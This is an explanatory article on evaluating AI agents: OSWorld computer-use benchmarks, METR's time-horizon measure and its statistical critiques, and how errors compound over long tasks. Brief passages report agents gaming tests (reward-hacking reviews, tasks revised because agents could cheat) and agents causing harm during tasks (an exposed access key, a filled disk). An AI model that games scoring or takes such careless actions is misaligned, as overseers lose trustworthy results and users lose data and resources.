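| 1 | The customer list | A click at (640, 92), on the search box |
| 2 | The cursor in the search box | The customer's name, followed by Enter |
| 3 | One matching customer | A double-click at (410, 238), on the name |
| 4 | The top of the customer's record | A scroll down |
| 5 | The address field | A triple-click at (530, 467), to select the old address |
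| 6 | The old address, highlighted | The new address |
| 7 | The new address | A click at (1130, 690), on "Save" |
| 8 | A message confirming the change | A final answer, with no tool call |

The harness can also send the page's structure as text. An accessibility tree, originally meant for screen readers, lists the buttons, fields and labels in a window. The model can then select the "Save" button by name instead of estimating its position. But some programs label their controls badly or draw them as plain images, so many agents rely on screenshots.

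### Missed clicks, changing screens and hidden facts

An agent can identify the right button and still miss it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a smartphone agent whose small errors in position could spoil a correct choice. Shrinking the screenshot makes such errors worse. If the screen is $W$ by $H$ pixels and the model receives an image of $w$ by $h$ pixels, the harness has to convert the model's coordinates $(x, y)$ to

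$$(X, Y) = \left(x\,\frac{W}{w},\; y\,\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

A checkbox 20 pixels wide on a 2,560-pixel-wide screen is only 10 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel-wide image of that screen, so a click six pixels to the side of its center in the image misses.

Timing causes other errors because the screen can change after the harness takes the screenshot. Suppose a payment page needs five seconds to respond and the harness waits three. The screenshot still shows the "Pay" button, so the model treats the click as failed and clicks again, perhaps paying twice. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the harness paused for three seconds after every action. The agents also added their own waits, which made up 13.9% of their actions.

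Some agents return several actions for one screenshot. This saves time, but the later actions can fail if the screen doesn't change as the model predicted. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks this way in an average of 103 passes, compared with 18.5% in 190.5 passes when it returned one action per pass. The completion rates differ by only about two tasks, so the drop in passes is the clearer benefit.

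Hidden state is a bigger problem on long tasks. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, match receipts to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records. No single screenshot shows all of this information. The agents did worst on tasks where they had to recover unstated facts, track many items or reconcile conflicting information. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

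### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

The original OSWorld from 2024 has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu Linux desktop, 101 of which involve more than one application. Its scoring programs check the result, such as a saved spreadsheet or a changed setting, and accept any way of reaching it. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists the original scores as 72.36% for people and 12.24% for the best model.

A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025. It fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. The human score comes from the original version, so it is only a rough comparison for agents tested on the corrected one. Still, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows the best agents scoring well above that human score.

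These tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. It includes working imitations of 31 websites, such as email and banking services. An agent can earn partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task, but a task counts as complete only if everything is right. The table combines these sources with later *OSWorld 2.0* results from Steel.dev.

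| Version | System | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | People | 72.36% | – |
| Original, 2024 | Best model | 12.24% | – |
| Verified, by June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | – |
| Verified, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| Verified, August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | – |
| 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| 2.0, company's own test | Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
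| 2.0, August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| 2.0, August release, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 solved most of the short tasks but only about a fifth of the long ones. In June, none of the models compared by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* have risen a lot since then, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1's run, so part of the increase may come from those changes. The partial scores are also easy to overrate, because an agent that collects every receipt for an expense claim but never submits it might score well even though the employee would not be reimbursed.

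### API or screen for the same job

Suppose the old desktop program also had an API. An agent could correct the address with one call to find the customer and another to update the record, then report the change. The table compares this with the eight-pass example. It assumes that the instructions and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens, each API step adds 300 and each screen step adds 1,500.

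| | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 3 | 8 |
| Input tokens processed | 15,900 | 82,000 |
| Waiting at three seconds per screen action | None | 21 seconds |
| Typical error | A missing or invalid argument | A missed click or an outdated screenshot |
| Usual sign of the error | An error message | A screen that may look almost right |

Operating the screen takes about five times as many input tokens as calling the API, though caching would reduce the difference in cost. The API isn't always safer, because if the model entered a valid customer number for the wrong person, the API would change that person's record without returning an error.

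In the June tests of *OSWorld 2.0*, agents could often choose between the screen and code, so the results offer indirect evidence about the effect of the interface. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks at a cost of about $25.50 per task, and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% at about $33.60. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. But GPT-5.5 did well when a task offered structured data and worse when important conditions appeared only on the screen.

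Agents are getting faster at operating a screen. A 2025 study cited by *cua-speedrun* (2026) found that agents took longer than people on the original OSWorld. In OpenAI's simulation of *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People took a median of about 96 minutes per task across the full set, but they finished the tasks, which Astra often failed to do.

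### When only the screen will do

Many older programs have no API, and others have one that lacks the function a task needs. A company may also use a supplier's website without permission to connect its own software to it. Some work is visual, such as adjusting a photograph or rebuilding a mechanical part in a design program. Agents that can use both APIs and a screen can read and change data through code and use the screen for the rest.

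When an agent uses an API, a harness can easily require the user's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The request should include details such as the amount and the recipient. For example, the retail agent in *τ²-Bench* has seven tools that change records and six that only read them, so the harness could require approval for those seven. On a screen, the same kind of click can open a menu or send a payment, and the coordinates alone don't show which. The model has to recognize the risky step, or another program has to check the screen before the click.

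Some harmful actions look routine. In safety checks for *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent accidentally exposed a secret access key when it uploaded a project to a code-sharing site. Another agent had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A rule that required approval only for payments and deletions would not have stopped either action.

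## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and a benchmark stops being useful once agents solve nearly all of it. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. The best models have gone from completing software tasks of about four minutes in 2023 to tasks of about a working week in 2026. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the exact figures are uncertain, especially for the newest models.

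### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) argues that agents often have the skills and knowledge for single steps but struggle to string many steps together. METR therefore chose task length as its measure, since longer tasks should be harder for them. The time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Looking up a fact online takes about four minutes. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes a task of about eight hours, in which a specialist speeds up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor. Every task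 has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR measures how long a task takes by hiring professionals, who average about five years' experience, and asking them to finish it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

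*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests agents. METR first uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the model. It then starts six independent runs on each test task, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards, people review runs that look like reward hacking and correct the scores where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

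### From test results to a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length has the same effect, whether from one hour to two or from four to eight.

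METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, which means maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i\big[s_i \log p_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability from the curve. The weight $w_i$ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. Four variations on one problem therefore count as much as two unrelated tasks.

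GPT-5 provides a worked example. A post by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the figures METR published in August 2025, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ must equal $\ln 4 = 1.386$ at 25 minutes. This gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} = \frac{1.386}{2.454} \approx 0.565.$$

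For an eight-hour task, $t$ is 480 minutes, and

$$P = \sigma\big(0.565 \times \log_2(137/480)\big) = \sigma(-1.02) \approx 0.26.$$

The same calculation gives a prediction for any other length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer, with each doubling in length multiplying its odds of success by about 0.57. It therefore had some chance at tasks much longer than its horizon and still failed some much shorter ones. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would be about half a minute on this curve. Measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to any faulty ones.

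The 50% figure also averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So the curve predicts the average success rate at a given length, but other features of a task largely determine whether a particular model can do it.

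### Running time, jobs and human time

A time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. Choi's coding agent worked for about 25 hours on a design tool, but this alone doesn't show that it had a 25-hour horizon, because nobody measured how long the same work would take a person. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go.

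METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as one long task, because different people or agents could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could automate. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an eight-hour horizon is better compared to a day's work by a new employee or freelancer than by someone who knows the project well. An experienced employee might need much less than eight hours for the same task. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the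 work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far below the values extrapolated from METR's chart.

### The trend and the change of tasks

METR's first study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR also considered a curve that eventually levels off. Such a curve looks almost exponential until growth starts to slow, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

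METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes the larger set of 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The table shows how the estimates changed, with confidence intervals in brackets.

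| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Every new estimate in the table is inside the old interval, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

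METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, which suggests that they were somewhat sensitive to which software was used. Changing the software had much less effect on the estimates than changing the tasks.

The growth rate depends on the starting date as well as the tasks. The table gives METR's doubling times and the yearly growth each implies.

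| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in more recent periods, so the change in tasks can't account for all of the acceleration. But the estimates of growth since 2024 cover a short period, and a few models can have a large effect on them. For 2023 onwards, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time with version 1.1 is 107 to 161 days.

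Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have put extra effort into these areas, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### When agents outgrow the tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, after correcting its calculations in early March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but withdrew the forecast in March as much too conservative.

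The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were still too hard for the model. The set included 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four of them reliably.

Suppose two agents have horizons of 100 and 200 hours, and their success falls with task length at the same rate as GPT-5's. On twenty 16-hour tasks, the curve predicts that the weaker agent will solve about 16 and the stronger one about 18. The only evidence that one horizon is twice the other would then be a difference of one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance or a scoring error.

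In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR needed to build much longer ones. Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of expert work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and some of the people might fail.

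### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update adds tasks much longer than the earlier ones. METR found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

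That doubling time is about 110 days, which means roughly tenfold growth in a year. It is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The new figure supports continued rapid growth but doesn't show further acceleration. At this rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 40 hours in a little over six months, which roughly matches the time between Opus 4.6 and the recent models.

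Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure. In earlier work, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out over a whole set, unless the experts tend to misjudge long tasks in the same direction. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and the results on those were weaker.

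### Other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the same model might handle a full day's work in one field and only a few minutes' work in another.

For example, a horizon measured on software tasks clearly does not carry over to computer use. METR's corrected estimate from March put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, but in the June tests of OSWorld 2.0, no model in the comparison by task length exceeded 163 minutes. The ratio between these figures means little because the two tests differ in scoring and in how people's times were estimated.

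In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated little with models' success at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon is much less informative in such cases. If a model succeeds about equally often on ten-minute and ten-hour tasks, the curve is almost flat, and a few results can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%.

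### How the fitted curve affects the horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of its own statistical choices after finding a mistake in the fitting software. The software had penalized large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The August figures for GPT-5 and both columns of estimates in the table above predate the correction.

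A more basic problem is that failures on very easy tasks can increase the estimated horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, so the log-likelihood heavily penalizes a failure on one of them. The fit reduces this penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which can push the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

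METR then tried other curves and other ways of handling the data. The table gives the effects on recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correction for random errors in human times | About 30% lower, but possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, but possibly 0–50% |
| Limiting all human times to eight hours | 10–15% lower | Less affected |
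| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; usually little change for others | Lower for most recent models |

Random errors in recorded task times inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones where the error made the time too long. The errors are large. METR estimates that the times of 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, compared with a factor of four for experts' estimates.

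A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks where the agent has to optimize a program or model. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also especially good at other optimization tasks.

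Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so METR's headline figures for recent models may be somewhat too high. But reasonable alternatives generally give results within the published confidence intervals. The choice of tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers it a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

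METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these are equal steps for a model. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve $f$, called a spline, that is shared by all models:

$$\ln\frac{P_j(t)}{1-P_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. Setting $f(x) = x$ and $\alpha_j = \beta \log_2 h_j$ gives METR's formula, except that every model has the same $\beta$. METR had found in March that a shared slope predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a separate slope for each model.

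The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For the models, a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and related tasks can be hard or easy together. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy on unseen tasks. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the splines give nearly the same result, so this criticism mainly affects the results for models from the GPT-4 period.

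Their analysis also supports METR's chart as a good record of the models' relative ability on these tasks, even where its conversion to human minutes is wrong. When they rescaled the ability scores $\alpha_j$ from the fuller version, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again on tasks longer than 30 hours, and that METR's straight-line fit could not reveal such a change.

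Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, require such a scale. The spline does not solve the problem, because its difficulty scale comes from the same set of tasks. The objection applies to claims about general capability, not to the narrower finding that models now complete software tasks that take people much longer than the tasks they could complete before.

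### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human time for each task were exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) drops that assumption and calculates how uncertainty in those times affects the horizons and doubling times.

The confidence intervals of the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR averages only successful human attempts, but if two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after ten, three hours probably understates how long the task takes a typical expert. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction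 for random errors would lower the horizons of the strongest models.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The formula helps explain why. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, each model's horizon would also be twice as long. On a logarithmic chart, this would move all the points up by the same distance and leave the slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged.

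The slope would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. Suppose the recorded time is $t' = c\,t^k$, where $t$ is the true time and $c$ and $k$ are constants. The recorded horizon $h'$ then satisfies

$$\log_2 h' = \log_2 c + k \log_2 h.$$

The constant $c$ only shifts the points, but $k$ multiplies the slope, so the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by $k$. With $k = 0.8$, a true doubling time of 88 days would be measured as 110 days.

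ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error of this kind, that METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. The times recorded for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks. This would make $k$ less than 1, and horizons would have been growing faster than METR's chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

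## Reliability over many steps and repeated attempts

METR's main time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, but many uses need agents to succeed far more often. Agents reach higher success rates only on shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on how errors build up during a run. Running an agent on the same task several times shows whether it can repeat a success.

### How small errors add up

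Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and the agent can't repair a mistake. The whole run then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
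| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the per-step success rate $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given overall success rate. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it would increase the number of steps the model can complete with 50% success from 69 to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task models can complete grows exponentially.

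Fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance that a step ruins the run falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that is right 99% of the time and fixes nine out of ten mistakes would have a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, instead of 69 if it fixed none. This is one reason tests and error messages help coding agents so much.

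### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University applies the same idea to METR's results, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its success rate halves with every further $h$ of task length, where $h$ is its 50% horizon:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Radioactive decay follows the same formula. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon, where $S(t) = 0.8$, is $0.322h$, and the 99% horizon is about $h/70$.

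Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. It does less well on GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with the published figure of 25. For GPT-5 on eight-hour tasks, it predicts a lower success rate than METR's curve does, 9% compared with 26%.

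The mistake in METR's fitting software, which made its curves too shallow, may explain part of this gap. But other models show the gap too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies a factor of about three.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

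$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is the half-life model, and with $\kappa$ below 1 the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Estimates of $\kappa$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At $\kappa = 0.6$, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 21 minutes, much closer to the published 25 minutes.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

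### Why success falls more slowly on long tasks

One explanation for a falling failure rate is that agents become safer as they work, perhaps because they have got past the hardest part. Another is that some tasks are easier than others, which can make the failure rate appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of each length have a half-life of four hours and the rest have one of 30 minutes. An agent would complete 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. At two hours, it would complete 71% and 6%, or 38% overall, whereas the half-life model would predict 30%, the square of 55%.

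Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. It would fit Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of the same task mostly have the same result.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of success against task length can't establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. For 19 of the 20 models Zhao examined in METR's newer data, the fitted curve is compatible with both a constant failure rate within each task and a rising one. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models.

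That analysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by having Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, work through 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next calculation. Each chain had a 24-step and a 48-step version that began identically, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

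The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause of the effect in both language models. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the result is a problem for both simple models, because the chance of getting a step right depended on the length of the task.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common words. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

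Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the first experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers made more of the earlier answers wrong, even in larger models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of errors. They also report the effect on ALFWorld and WebShop, which are closer to real agent tasks.

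Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old turns from the context also helped models that did not reason.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Among three models from 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each addition were equally likely to fail, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step. However, an agent with a command line could do the sum in a few lines of code. The test also counts any mistake as final, so it doesn't measure how well agents repair their work.

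A newer experiment suggests that reliability depends on the kind of work the steps involve. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, add two numbers and identify whether the record had appeared before.

The counter was right in all 8,000 steps of the main test, and addition errors rose little if at all. But the error rate for spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors came from records last seen at least 150 steps earlier and from new records that the model mistook for repeats. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier did not become harder to spot.

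Serval then added 10 to the counter in the model's own earlier answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, every run returned to the correct count within two steps. This is a simpler problem than self-conditioning, since the model carried one error forward without necessarily making new ones.

Mittal tested mostly small or old models, which also became less accurate during long runs. They got 58% of steps right in the first third of a run and 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from an error.

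### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent has made $n$ attempts at a task and succeeded in $c$ of them, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

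Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different groups of $k$ runs that can be chosen from the $n$ runs. The first fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and $k$ is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and pass@4 is 100%. Fifteen groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. With $k = 1$, both measures are 75%.

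The 100% is an estimate from eight runs and doesn't mean that the agent could never fail four times in a row. If its true success rate were 75%, the chance of at least one success in four would be 99.6%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the measured success rate straight into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average. For similar reasons, putting it into $p^k$ overestimates pass^k on average. The estimates also require each attempt to start afresh, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Files left over from an earlier attempt, for example, would change the task.

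Pass@k suits work where a good checker can pick out the successful attempt and failures do little harm, such as searching for a proof that Lean can verify. Without one, the user might have one correct answer among four and no way to tell which it is. The original τ-bench paper introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly however the conversation goes. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because success after several retries doesn't match how people would use the agent.

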